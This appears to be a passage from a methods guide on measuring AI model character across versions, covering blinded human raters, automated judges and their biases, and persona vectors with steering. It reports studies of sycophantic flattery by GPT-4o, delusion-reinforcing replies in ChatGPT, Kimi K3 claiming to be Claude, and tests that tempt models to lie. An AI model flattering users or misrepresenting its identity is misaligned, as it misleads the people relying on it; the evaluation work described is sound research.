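A change can also be obvious in one setting and undetectable in another. Kaplan trained one copy of the small model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, and another copy only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores for declining unneeded resources differed by 1.2 points, and the 90% interval for the difference was within 3 points of zero. With reasoning switched off, the difference was 30 points. A developer who tested the first model only with reasoning on could wrongly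 conclude that its character was unchanged for all users.

Training on correct advice alone lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points. Comparing the harmful version with the original would therefore have mixed the effect of harmful advice with the effect of training on advice at all. Comparing it with the correct-advice version helps separate the two. Similarly, a developer who wants to know which part of an update softened the adviser can train a control version without that part.

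### GPT-4o and GPT-5

After GPT-5 was released, many users complained that it was colder than GPT-4o. Surge AI tested this complaint with 490 paid raters and 850 conversations. Each rater wrote a prompt on a topic such as a difficult personal decision, and both models replied. Surge randomly labeled the models "Model A" and "Model B" in each conversation. The raters preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and the other 9% were ties.

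Surge calls this a "clear preference" for GPT-4o but gives no margin of error. Even if all 850 conversations were independent, the 95% interval for the five-point lead would run from about −1 to 11 points. Some people must have rated several conversations, so the real interval may be wider. Surge funded the study and sells human evaluations and training data to AI companies, so it has an interest in showing that such evaluations matter.

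Raters marked GPT-4o as at least somewhat sycophantic in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2%, a difference too large to be explained by chance. They also found GPT-4o emotionally intelligent more often. GPT-5 offered more follow-up questions, usually phrased as "If you like, I can…", so raters who had used it that month might have recognised it.

Because the raters wrote their own prompts, the conversations probably resembled what they would ask a chatbot in private. Both models answered each prompt, so the comparison was still paired. But Surge asked for personal topics and left out technical ones, so the results provide little evidence about coding. A later version would have to answer the same stored prompts for a fair comparison.

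The vote also measured preference rather than recognition, so a nearly even result could come from two identical models or from two very different ones that appeal to equal numbers of people. Surge described GPT-4o and GPT-5 as a sycophantic friend and a polite professional, which suggests that they were quite different. To find out whether GPT-4o's character survived, Surge would have had to show raters examples of GPT-4o's replies and ask them to pick out new ones from among other models' replies, then repeat the test with GPT-5's replies in place of the new GPT-4o ones.

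A public voting site that VentureBeat described also hid whether each reply came from GPT-4o or GPT-5. Its anonymous developer told both models to write short, unformatted replies, because formatting made them too easy to identify. A slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. People chose whether to post, so this isn't a reliable estimate, and the instruction may have removed some of the warmth that GPT-4o's admirers liked.

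Neither comparison used ChatGPT as its users saw it. Surge used the API, which lets programs send requests to a model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API with the ChatGPT website in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model played a user drawn to conspiracies or delusions, and two research assistants scored ChatGPT's replies for behaviours such as flattery and pushback. On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much as it did on the website, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less. A study that used only the API would therefore have exaggerated the change between versions.

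The human assistants who gave these scores were not blinded. They pasted the messages into ChatGPT themselves, so they knew which model they were grading. Their scores for individual behaviours also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41.

When two versions' ratings differ, asking people to describe how the replies differ can help explain why. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, people tended to prefer GPT-3.5's replies to those of the newer GPT-4o. People who examined 60 conversation turns on which the two models' scores differed found GPT-4o's replies wordier and less engaging.

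### Traits across three model families

Findeis and colleagues tracked the traits of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models over about a year. They gave each model 500 English prompts from Arena users and compared every reply with GPT-4o's reply to the same prompt. An automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided which reply showed more of a trait, such as confidence or use of bold type. No people rated these replies, though the researchers separately compared the judge's labels with human labels.

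They summarise each trait with a number called strength. In their implementation, this is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the model as showing more of the trait, minus the share in which it chose GPT-4o. A strength of 1 means the judge chose the model every time, and 0 means it chose the two equally often.

The three families differed little in how often they raised ethical considerations, but a lot in their use of bold and italics. They became more alike in how much they complimented users. ChatGPT's traits changed more from version to version than Claude's or Gemini's, which fits the complaints about GPT-5. But each family had only three or four models, and the Claude series switched from the Sonnet line to the larger Opus, so some of its changes may reflect a different kind of model rather than a newer version.

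The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick differed much more. The version on Arena had a strength of 0.95 for enthusiasm relative to the public one, so the judge found it more enthusiastic in at least 95% of pairs. It was also wordier (0.97) and less formal (−0.37). An automated judge is unlikely to be wrong about differences this large, and raters would probably have noticed them too. But both versions shared the name Llama 4 Maverick, so people who saw the Arena results could easily have assumed they applied to the model Meta had released.

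### Changes under an unchanged name

A model can also change without getting a new name. A company makes what Abraham and Bucknall call a silent update when it materially changes how a deployed system behaves without disclosing the change. The company might retrain the model, edit its system prompt, replace a safety filter or send some requests to a different model.

General names are especially risky for a study because the model behind them can change. The name "deepseek-chat" referred to a succession of models over ten documented releases in 19 months. All nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined also offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. None of the seven with both an API and a chatbot says which dated version its chatbot runs. Even with a dated name, outsiders can't check the company's claim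 that the model is still the same.

Such changes can be large. When Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports a case in which Grok 4 changed on its website but not through the API. In October 2025, the website version gave scores from 10 to 92 when asked to rate a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. Two weeks later, its scores were all between 70 and 75, though xAI had announced no new version. The average score through the API stayed at 24.8. The paper attributes the shift to an undisclosed change in configuration, which is likely but unconfirmed.

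Software can monitor for some of these changes cheaply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token and records the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. Hourly checks of one model cost about $0.14 a year. Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 model services and found 37 likely changes, none of them at OpenAI. Researchers can use this kind of alarm to decide when to collect new replies, but not to determine whether the character has changed, because a technical adjustment may alter the probabilities without any effect a reader would notice. The method would also have missed the change to Grok's website.

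For as long as the old version's name remains available, researchers can give it the same prompts again in each round and have raters judge the fresh replies together with the stored ones. This can detect changes that readers would notice. The table shows how this differs from the other comparisons.

| Comparison | What a real difference suggests |
|---|---|
| Two samples from version 1, collected and rated together | A fault in the study |
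| The same stored replies, rated in March and in September | The raters have changed |
| Stored and fresh replies from version 1, rated together | The service behind the name has changed |
| Versions 1 and 2, collected and rated together | The versions differ |

If the fresh replies differ from the stored ones, researchers should treat them as coming from a new version and give that version its own column in the map, because merging the two sets would give an average that describes neither version.

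### Kimi K3 and Claude

One model's character can also appear in another company's model. Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, sometimes introduced itself as Claude, and Anthropic has said that Moonshot trained its models on millions of exchanges with Claude. *Unprompted, Kimi K3 claimed to be Claude in 40% of direct queries* describes a test of whether Kimi had acquired Claude's character or only its name.

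The 40% comes from ten queries on 17 July 2026, in which Kimi identified itself as Claude four times. Three days later, the same service gave its own name in all ten repeats and did not claim to be Claude in 40 further queries. Moonshot had probably fixed the behaviour without announcing it. Without the stored replies from 17 July, nobody could have studied it afterwards.

The researchers also looked for Claude's verbal habits in situations that rewarded the model for lying. Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced its honest answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of replies. Kimi did so in 11%, whether or not a system prompt told it that it was Claude. Kimi used em dashes in 95% of replies, close to GPT-5.2's 92%, while Sonnet used none. Kimi was almost always honest, but so were Claude and GPT-5.2, so honesty couldn't show which of them it resembled.

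Another Chinese model, GLM 5.2, responded differently to a system prompt telling it that it was Claude. Its use of the "direct with you" phrases rose from 12% to 42%. But it overdid the imitation, writing "I appreciate" in 61% of replies, against 1% for Sonnet, and using em dashes in 93%.

The evidence on Kimi is mixed. The frontier models that Desai and colleagues tested mistook Kimi's writing for Claude's and mentioned its dry wit. Both results may be right, because a model could share Claude's humour in an essay without using Claude's phrases when someone tempts it to lie. The researchers chose those phrases by hand for one kind of situation and call that part of their work exploratory.

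Blinded raters could help to settle whether Kimi has the same character as Claude. They would read examples of Claude's replies, then see pairs of replies and pick the one they think is Claude's. Some pairs would contain replies from Kimi and a third company's model, and others would contain replies from Kimi and Claude. If raters usually picked Kimi in the first kind of pair but Claude in the second, Kimi's character would recognisably resemble Claude's without being the same. If they did no better than chance in the second kind, even with enough prompts to establish equivalence, people could not tell the two characters apart in those tasks.

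The same design could compare an imitator with a model's official successor. Suppose raters who have read examples of version 1 of the adviser pick version 2 over a foil 60% of the time, and pick a rival company's imitation over the same foil 74% of the time. Users who miss version 1 might then find more of its character in the rival's model than in version 2.

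## Extending the map with automated judges

Comparing two versions can take thousands of human judgements, and a map has many cells. Most studies of character therefore use an automated judge. In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) collected 102,560 replies from nine recent models and GPT-4o. Paying people $20 an hour to read each reply once, at a minute per reply, would have cost about $34,000. Researchers also had few established methods to choose from. In *Opening the black box of character training*, Lambert (2025) writes that no evaluations of character training existed when he and his co-authors built theirs.

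### What human ratings have to establish first

Before a judge fills in any cells, researchers need to know its bias, which is the average difference between its scores and people's. They also need to know how often it agrees with people about individual replies, since a judge can match the human average by making equal numbers of mistakes in both directions. For the blunt adviser, they could proceed as follows:

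1. Write and revise the judge's prompt on the development replies, giving the judge the same description and examples that the raters see. Then fix the prompt, the judge model and its settings.
2. Run the judge on held-out replies that people have already rated, and calculate its bias and agreement separately for each cell.
3. Compare its agreement with people to the agreement between one person and another. If it falls short in a cell by more than a limit chosen in advance, leave that cell to people.
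4. Run the judge on the remaining replies and correct its averages for the bias.
5. Check it again whenever the judge or the rated model changes.

Checking each cell matters because a judge might do well on advice but call every short reply about code blunt.

### Pairs that are too easy

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examines when persona vectors for traits such as cruelty and humour form during a model's training. GPT-4.1-mini scored the model's texts for each trait from 0 to 100. To check these scores, two people compared pairs of texts. One agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 109 of 120 pairs and the other on 173 of 190, or 91% in both cases.

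In every pair, however, the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. Agreement on such pairs shows that the judge can tell a cruel text from a kind one, but hardly tests whether a text scored 55 shows more of the trait than one scored 45. This distinction mattered because the researchers used a text to build a persona vector only if it scored above 50.

As a rough calculation, suppose the pairs were typically 75 points apart, and that agreement depends only on the size of the gap and follows a cumulative bell curve. Then 91% agreement at 75 points implies 64% at 20 points and 57% at 10, where guessing gives 50%. A judge like this could detect a large change in a model's average score, but would be a poor guide to which of two similar replies is blunter. Moskvoretskii and colleagues advise caution about small differences between stages of training.

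The human sample should therefore include replies from the whole scale and pairs with similar scores. It also needs enough cases of each kind. In the same study, GPT-4.1 identified all six texts that people had labelled sadistic, with no false alarms, but with only six cases the true detection rate could be as low as 54%.

### Agreement trait by trait

Findeis and colleagues avoided this problem by checking their judge on a random sample of pairs. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs of replies for ten traits without seeing the judge's decisions. They first decided whether a trait was relevant to the pair, then which reply showed more of it. The table gives the percentage agreement for four of the traits. The choice columns count only pairs for which both the researchers and the judge marked the trait as relevant.

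| Trait | Judge and people: relevance | Judge and people: choice | Two people: relevance | Two people: choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 82 | 95 | 68 | 89 |
| More polite | 74 | 87 | 78 | 100 |
| More confident | 67 | 84 | 79 | 67 |
| More factually correct | 82 | 64 | 90 | 90 |
| Mean of all ten | 80 | 88 | 82 | 88 |

The automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people about which reply was more factually correct only 64% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 90% of the time. Based on the means alone, the judge could replace either person.

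The judge's apparent advantage over a person in rating confidence comes partly from how the researchers combined the human labels. When the two people chose opposite replies, the combined label counted the trait as irrelevant, so the judge's choice score left out the pairs that people found hardest. Taking three votes from the judge raised its mean choice agreement to 95%, but that figure has a similar flaw because the researchers dropped any pair on which the votes differed.

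People also found it hard to agree on whether a trait was relevant. For politeness, they agreed on 78% of pairs, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect. An automated judge therefore has no clear human standard to match for relevance, and researchers may need to give raters better instructions before trying to improve the judge.

Most of the ten traits concern length, layout or whether the model answers the question. The check left out the toolkit's 30 other traits, including humour, enthusiasm and casual language. A good average for the ten is weak evidence that the judge measures traits such as humour well.

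### Near misses

An automated judge can also do as well as people on distant foils but worse on near ones. Besides using three human raters, Li and colleagues tested automated judges on larger samples of the same easy pairs (opposite personalities) and hard pairs (different traits).

| Who rated the replies | Easy pairs correct | Hard pairs correct | Hard groups correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 99.6% | 90.5% | 75.0% |
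| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 79.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5, one overall score | 85.9% | 71.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5, three separate questions | 97.6% | 80.9% | 68.2% |

GPT-5.4 was about as good as people on the easy pairs but 11 points worse on the hard ones. Judges often gave high scores to replies that suited the conversation but not the personality. For the adviser, a judge that easily rejects a cheerful assistant could still accept a sibling version that is blunt but careless with money.

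Li and colleagues developed the method in the last row. A judge model assesses a reply's aim, its attitude to the other person and its wording separately. For each, it assigns probabilities to "fits the personality", "unclear" and "does not fit". The method averages the probability of "fits the personality" across the three aspects. This requires access to the judge's probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

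The method's large lead over GPT-5.4 in the last column is probably due in part to ties. To get a group right, a judge must score the right match strictly above both wrong ones. Scores from 1 to 5 often tie, while averages of probabilities rarely do. For pairs, where a tie counts as half, the lead is less than two points. Asking separate questions helped the small Qwen model a great deal, even on pairs.

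These results measure people and judges against an answer key, on different samples. Before using a judge in a map, researchers also need to know whether it agrees with people about the same replies, including the ones people get wrong. If raters mistake a sibling version for the adviser, a judge that correctly tells the two apart is a worse measure of recognisability to people.

### Letting a model choose its traits

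The evaluation that Maiya and colleagues built for character training uses a judge in a different way. It works like a tournament between traits:

1. A system prompt offers the model two one-word traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells it to adopt one without saying which.
2. The model answers a real user's prompt from WildChat.
3. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the reply and decides which trait the model chose.
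4. The chosen trait counts as the winner of a match, and the results of 25,000 matches give every trait an Elo score.

Elo scores come from chess and are Bradley–Terry strengths in a different unit. A trait with a score of 1,200 should beat one with 1,000 in 76% of matches.

Unlike a questionnaire, the tournament scores what the model writes rather than what it claims about itself. Because it covers about 150 traits, it can also reveal changes that nobody was looking for. Before character training, Gemma 3 4B chose "anxious" more than any other trait under one version of the instructions. The method could also distinguish between two similar characters. Training on a character devoted to human flourishing made Llama 3.1 8B favour ethical traits and avoid sycophantic ones, while the loving character made it more contemplative and gentle. Lambert expects tests like this to become common because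 they are easy to run.

But a model that has to pick from two traits is not writing its ordinary replies, so if it chooses "poetic" over "pedantic", users won't necessarily find it poetic. The judge may also infer a choice that the model didn't make. If a model is told to choose between "methodical" and "poetic" but ignores the instruction and writes its usual orderly answer, the judge will probably name "methodical", and that trait's score will rise.

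This could affect the findings of Krishna and colleagues, who ran the tournament on nine models with the same judge and 144 traits. Traits such as structured, methodical and analytical ranked high for all nine, and the correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.76. The researchers conclude that developers have converged on similar characters. They may be right, but the models would also look alike if the judge defaulted to "methodical" in unclear cases, and the researchers report no comparison with human raters.

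Two controls would help. Researchers could secretly assign one of the two traits to the model, so that they know the right answer, and count how often the judge finds it. They could also give the judge ordinary replies that the model wrote without being offered any traits, and see which traits the judge names anyway.

A habit of the judge is less able to explain the differences between models. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th place and "patient" rose from 79th to 17th. To test whether people notice this change in normal use, human readers could compare ordinary replies from both models and say which is more poetic, or answer "neither".

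In the character-training experiments, GLM 4.5 Air also wrote the replies used to train the small models' characters. A small model may have learned GLM's way of sounding gentle, and GLM may then rate that style as gentle when it acts as judge. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this possible circularity and suggest repeating the test with other judges. If people also rated the replies as gentle, that would be stronger evidence, because their idea of gentleness doesn't come from GLM.

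### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also favour models from its own family. Krishna and colleagues left newer GLM models out of their study for this reason. Hiding the models' names doesn't solve the problem, since the best language models can often identify which developer's model wrote an unlabelled text. A judge could favour related models because it recognises them, or because it scores their writing style highly.

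Findeis and colleagues tested for such a bias by having Claude Haiku 4.5 repeat the ratings that Gemini 2.5 Flash had made of ten models on 40 traits. The table shows the results for politeness, averaged within each family. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and positive numbers mean the judge rated the models more polite than GPT-4o.

| Models rated | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
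| Three Gemini models | 0.07 | −0.33 | 0.40 |
| Four Claude models | −0.18 | −0.30 | 0.12 |
| Three GPT models | −0.11 | −0.41 | 0.30 |

The Gemini judge gave all three families higher politeness scores than the Claude judge did. The GPT models belong to neither judge's family, so their gap of 0.30 is an estimate of the general difference between the judges. The gap is 0.10 larger for the Gemini models and 0.18 smaller for the Claude models. Both differences are in the direction we would expect if each judge favoured its own family.

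Averaged over all 40 traits, the effect was only 0.025 for the Gemini models and 0.016 for the Claude models, because positive and negative effects cancelled. The typical size for a single trait was 0.11 for Gemini and 0.07 for Claude, and the largest was 0.54, so a small average bias is not a reason to trust a judge on every trait.

Some large disagreements between the judges were unrelated to model family. The Gemini judge found GPT-5.1 about as casual as GPT-4o (0.03), while the Claude judge found it much more casual (0.63). Still, the two judges usually ranked the ten models in a similar order, with a median correlation of 0.83.

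Comparing two judges can't show which of them is wrong. The Gemini judge may overrate its own family's politeness, or the two judges may define politeness differently in a way that happens to suit Gemini's style. If the Gemini judge scores Gemini models higher than blinded human raters do, but scores other models about the same as they do, it favours its own family by the standard the map uses.

Another approach, used in *EigenBench* (2025), is to have a group of models rate one another's replies against a written list of values. The method gives more weight to judges whose own replies the group rates highly. Using many judges reduces the influence of any single model's favouritism, but not of a bias that most of the models share.

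### Correcting the judge's averages

Researchers can use a small human sample to correct a large set of automated ratings. The method is called prediction-powered inference. If $\bar J_N$ is the judge's average on a large set of $N$ replies, and $\bar J_n$ and $\bar H_n$ are the judge's and people's averages on a smaller random set of $n$ replies, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar J_N + (\bar H_n - \bar J_n)$$

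In an invented example, the judge labels 5,000 of the adviser's replies as blunt or not blunt, and its labels average 0.70. On another 300 replies, the judge's labels average 0.72 and people's average 0.64. The judge is 0.08 too high on these, so the corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62.

The correction removes the average bias but adds uncertainty from the human sample. If the two samples are separate, the variance of the estimate is

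$$\frac{\sigma_J^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{H-J}^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_J^2$ is the variance of the judge's scores and $\sigma_{H-J}^2$ is the variance of the difference between people and judge. With 5,000 automated ratings the first term is tiny. The second depends on how often the judge and people disagree about individual replies.

Suppose the judge and the human raters agree on 84% of the 300 replies. If all the ratings are independent, the 95% margin for the corrected estimate is ±0.046, compared with ±0.054 for the human ratings alone. Researchers would need about 416 human ratings to get the same precision without the judge, so the 5,000 automated ratings add only as much precision as about 116 more human ones. If the agreement were 70%, the margin would be ±0.063, which is wider than for the human ratings alone, and the researchers would do better to ignore the judge.

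A refinement avoids that outcome by giving the judge a weight, $\lambda$, between 0 and 1:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar H_n + \lambda(\bar J_N - \bar J_n)$$

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the human ratings. With 84% agreement, the best weight is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 0.63 with a margin of ±0.042.

The correction fails if the human sample doesn't represent the replies that the judge rated. It can also give the right overall average but wrong values for individual cells. Suppose half of the adviser's 5,000 replies are advice and half are about debugging, and the judge mistakes ordinary terseness about code for bluntness:

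| Cell | Judge's average | What people would say | Judge's average minus 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Debugging code | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Subtracting the same 0.08 from both cells makes the adviser look gentler than it is in advice and blunter than it is in debugging. If people had rated only advice, the correction would have been 0.02, and even the overall estimate would have been wrong, at 0.68.

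Each cell therefore needs its own human ratings. With 150 in each of these two cells, the margins would be roughly ±0.07. Researchers with fewer ratings can use partial pooling to estimate the bias in each cell, but they may miss a cell where the judge is unusually bad.

A judge's bias can also differ between versions of a model. Suppose people would call 62% of replies blunt for both versions of the adviser, but version 2 is often blunt through dry jokes that the judge fails to detect. The judge might give 0.70 for version 1 and 0.60 for version 2. Subtracting version 1's error of 0.08 from both scores would give 0.62 and 0.52, wrongly suggesting that version 2 is less blunt. Researchers therefore need new human ratings for each new version. They can check a new judge without collecting more ratings by running it on stored replies that people have already rated, as long as nobody used those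 replies to write the judge's prompt.

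## How internal measures of character are built

Automated judges and human raters read the same text, so the same cues can mislead both. An internal measure uses the model's activations instead. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers that each produce 4,096 numbers for every token, according to *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to reduce these activations to one score per trait. Researchers find the direction in which activations differ between replies that show the trait and replies that don't, then measure how far a new reply's activations lie along that direction.

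### Making a persona vector

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, made a vector for altruism in the small open model Qwen2.5 7B:

1. **Write prompts.** Five instructions encouraged altruism, for example by asking for a focus on helping others even at personal cost. Five others encouraged self-interest.
2. **Generate replies.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas, on topics such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. Qwen answered each one under all ten instructions, which made 500 replies.
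3. **Filter.** GPT-4.1-mini scored each reply for altruism from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept a pair only if the encouraged reply scored at least 50 and the discouraged one scored less.
4. **Average.** For each reply, they averaged the activations at a given layer over all of the reply's tokens.
5. **Subtract.** They took the difference within each pair, then averaged the differences.

If $P_i$ and $N_i$ are the averaged activations of the encouraged and discouraged replies in pair $i$, and $S$ is the set of pairs that passed the filter, the persona vector is

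$$v = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}(P_i - N_i)$$

The subtraction removes much of what the two replies share, such as the subject of the dilemma. But if a model writes shorter replies when told to be blunt, the vector includes the difference in length as well as the bluntness. *SYNC* (2026) therefore makes too strong a claim when it says that two averaged replies to the same prompt differ only in how they express the persona.

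The filter matters because models don't always follow the instructions. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) made vectors for six traits in Llama 3.1 8B. The toxicity and sycophancy vectors worked poorly at first, partly because the model refused many requests and the judge misclassified replies. Generating more replies and using a stronger judge solved both problems.

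A pair with scores of 51 and 49 would still pass a cut-off of 50. Researchers who want the two replies in a pair to differ clearly could require a gap of, say, 40 points, but they would then discard more replies.

### Scoring a new reply

To score a new reply, researchers project its activations, $a$, onto the vector. Sun and Zhang use the dot product $a \cdot v$, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. Karny and colleagues also divide by the squared length of the vector:

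$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

Suppose a layer of a model produces only two numbers, and the model answers two requests for advice, once when told to be blunt and once when told to be gentle.

| Request | Blunt reply | Gentle reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a bakery | (4, 6) | (2, 1) | (2, 5) |
| Taking out a loan | (9, 5) | (5, 2) | (4, 3) |
| Average | (6.5, 5.5) | (3.5, 1.5) | (3, 4) |

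The bluntness vector is (3, 4), and its squared length is 3² + 4² = 25. A new reply with activations (6, 3) scores

$$s = \frac{6 \times 3 + 3 \times 4}{25} = 1.2$$

The same formula gives the average blunt reply a score of 1.66 and the average gentle one 0.66. This version of the formula always puts the two averages 1 apart, so the new reply is just over halfway from gentle to blunt.

Zero has no special meaning on this scale. In the example, even the average gentle reply scores well above zero. Karny and colleagues built a chat display that labelled positive scores "empathetic" and negative ones "unempathetic", but nothing in the formula makes zero the boundary between them. Reporting where a score lies between the two averages is safer.

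### What steering adds

A projection can correlate with a trait without reflecting what causes it, so changing the projection may not change the trait. For example, a vector that mostly reflected reply length would give blunt replies high scores if blunt replies were short.

Steering tests whether the direction affects behaviour. While the model writes, researchers add a multiple of the vector to its activations:

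$$\tilde{a} = a + \beta v$$

In the two-number example, setting $\beta$ to 1 moves the activations from (6, 3) to (9, 7) and the score from 1.2 to 2.2. The prompt stays the same, so if the model's replies become blunter on average, the added vector must have caused the change.

Sun and Zhang used a game in which the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. Qwen gave $15 on average without steering, and up to $55 when $\beta$ was 3. With steering, its reasoning also used "utility" less often and "kind" more often.

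Steering away from altruism worked less well. It made the model slightly more selfish at first, but stronger steering increased its offers again in two of the games. The projections were about the same with instructions that encouraged selfishness as with no instructions. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism in the model's activations, though the model may simply be selfish by default. If bluntness behaves similarly, a low score might not distinguish a gentle reply from an ordinary one.

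Steering a model strongly enough in any direction can disrupt it, so steering experiments need controls. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared their persona vectors with random and shuffled ones. It also helps to check whether steering changes anything besides the trait. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) steered three models along seven traits as the models answered school exam questions, and GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 0 to 1. Steering Qwen3 4B towards humour lowered its average grade by 0.42. Steering it towards the opposite of any of the seven traits also lowered its grades, and some of the steered models' answers contained invented evidence or contradicted themselves. None of the effects was statistically significant in the larger Qwen3 32B. Raters of a small steered model might therefore be reacting to a breakdown in its replies rather than to the trait.

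Steering is also a poor test of whether a vector is precise. Moskvoretskii and colleagues made vectors at different points in the training of OLMo-3 7B. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Early vectors could still steer the finished chat model. A vector can therefore be close enough to the right direction to change behaviour but still give inaccurate scores.

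Training provides another causal test. Anthropic used persona vectors to estimate how much training on each conversation in a large set of real ones would increase a trait. Models trained on the conversations with the highest sycophancy estimates became the most sycophantic, so a developer might use the method to predict a change in character before training a new version. The method also found some harmful examples that an automated judge had missed.

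### Prompts and token positions

The contrasting prompts determine what the vector measures, whatever its label. Wu and Henriksson's instructions for their "impolite" vector included "Be direct and blunt without concern for social niceties or courtesy." A vector made this way would mix bluntness with rudeness. To separate them, both sets of prompts should ask for courtesy, and only one should ask for bluntness.

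The format of the prompts matters too. Moskvoretskii and colleagues elicited evil behaviour through character descriptions, dialogues and stories, and found that each format brought out somewhat different aspects of it. The vectors mostly worked across formats, but the one from dialogues raised the evil score in stories by only 3.7 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant, compared with 18.8 points in dialogues. Which model writes the prompts seems to matter less. In *PERSONA* (2026), vectors still steered Llama 3 8B well when small open models had written the prompts.

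Researchers also choose which tokens to use. Wu and Henriksson calculated each vector in three ways, from the average over the prompt, the average over the reply and the last token of the prompt, and used the reply average in their experiments. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* uses the last token of the prompt, to capture the model's state before it starts writing. Karny and colleagues built their vectors from averages over replies but applied them to the last token of the user's message, so that their display could update before the reply appeared.

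Suppose the adviser answers the bakery question three times, and one reply is gentle. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same each time, so a score taken there can't account for why raters find one reply gentler than the others, but a score averaged over the reply can. However, researchers can calculate the averaged score for any text, including text the model didn't write, so it may show that the model has processed blunt writing and not that it tends to write bluntly. For a behavioural map, scores averaged over the reply are easier to match with ratings, while scores from the end of the prompt are closer to a prediction.

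### Choosing a layer

Sun and Zhang used layer 20 of 28 because its effects were stable and easy to interpret. Wu and Henriksson picked a layer near the middle of each model, following earlier work. Karny and colleagues chose layer 11 of 32 more systematically. For each trait, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote ten system prompts at each of ten levels of intensity, from the opposite of the trait at level 1 to the most possible at level 10. The researchers combined each prompt with 20 questions and measured how closely the projection scores followed the intended levels.

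A straight-line relationship accounted for at least 90% of the variation in scores ($R^2 \ge 0.90$) for each of the six traits at layer 11, the layer with the highest average $R^2$. $R^2$ would probably be a little lower on new material, because the layer was chosen using these same results and half of the questions came from the set used to build the vectors.

Three people also rated 60 of the system prompts, and their ratings differed from the intended levels by about one point on average. This shows that Claude could write prompts of roughly the right intensity, but not that people would perceive the same intensity in the replies, which nobody rated.

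Intended and perceived intensity can differ for several reasons. The model may refuse to be as toxic as instructed, or give much the same polite reply at levels 1 to 4. Readers may miss a difference the model produced, or judge it by their own standards. The scores were taken just after the model processed the system prompt, so they may partly reflect the wording of the instructions and could rise with the intended level even if the replies hardly changed.

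The invented figures below show how this could lead to the wrong choice of layer.

| Bluntness requested (1–10) | Bluntness raters perceive (1–7) | Score at layer 11 | Score at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Layer 11 has an $R^2$ of 1 with the requested levels and 0.88 with the raters' scores. For layer 20, the two values are reversed. Researchers who want to measure what people perceive should therefore choose the layer using ratings of development replies.

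### When one judge selects and grades

Sun and Zhang used GPT-4.1-mini both to select the replies used to build their vectors and to grade the steered replies. They acknowledge that this creates "potential circularity", because any bias in the judge affects both steps. Suppose the judge wrongly rates short replies as blunt. It would select short replies as examples of bluntness, so the vector would partly represent brevity. Steering would then make the replies shorter, the judge would rate them as blunter, and the vector would appear to work.

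Sun and Zhang's experiments with a forgiveness vector show how much a judge's ratings can differ from behaviour. In one game, the model decided how much money to entrust to a partner who had previously kept everything. As steering increased, GPT-4.1-mini rated the replies as more forgiving, but the model entrusted less money. It talked about rebuilding confidence while recommending small amounts. Sun and Zhang could spot the conflict because they could compare the ratings with a sum of money, which is usually not possible with ordinary advice.

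It helps to use one judge to filter replies and another to grade steered replies. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) filtered replies with GPT-4.1-mini but graded the harmfulness of steered replies with DeepSeek-V3, which agreed with a human evaluator on 91.6% of 200 samples. Two judges can still make the same mistake, so blinded human ratings of steered and unsteered replies would provide a check that doesn't depend on either model, especially if some replies were steered with a random vector of the same length.

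### The Assistant Axis

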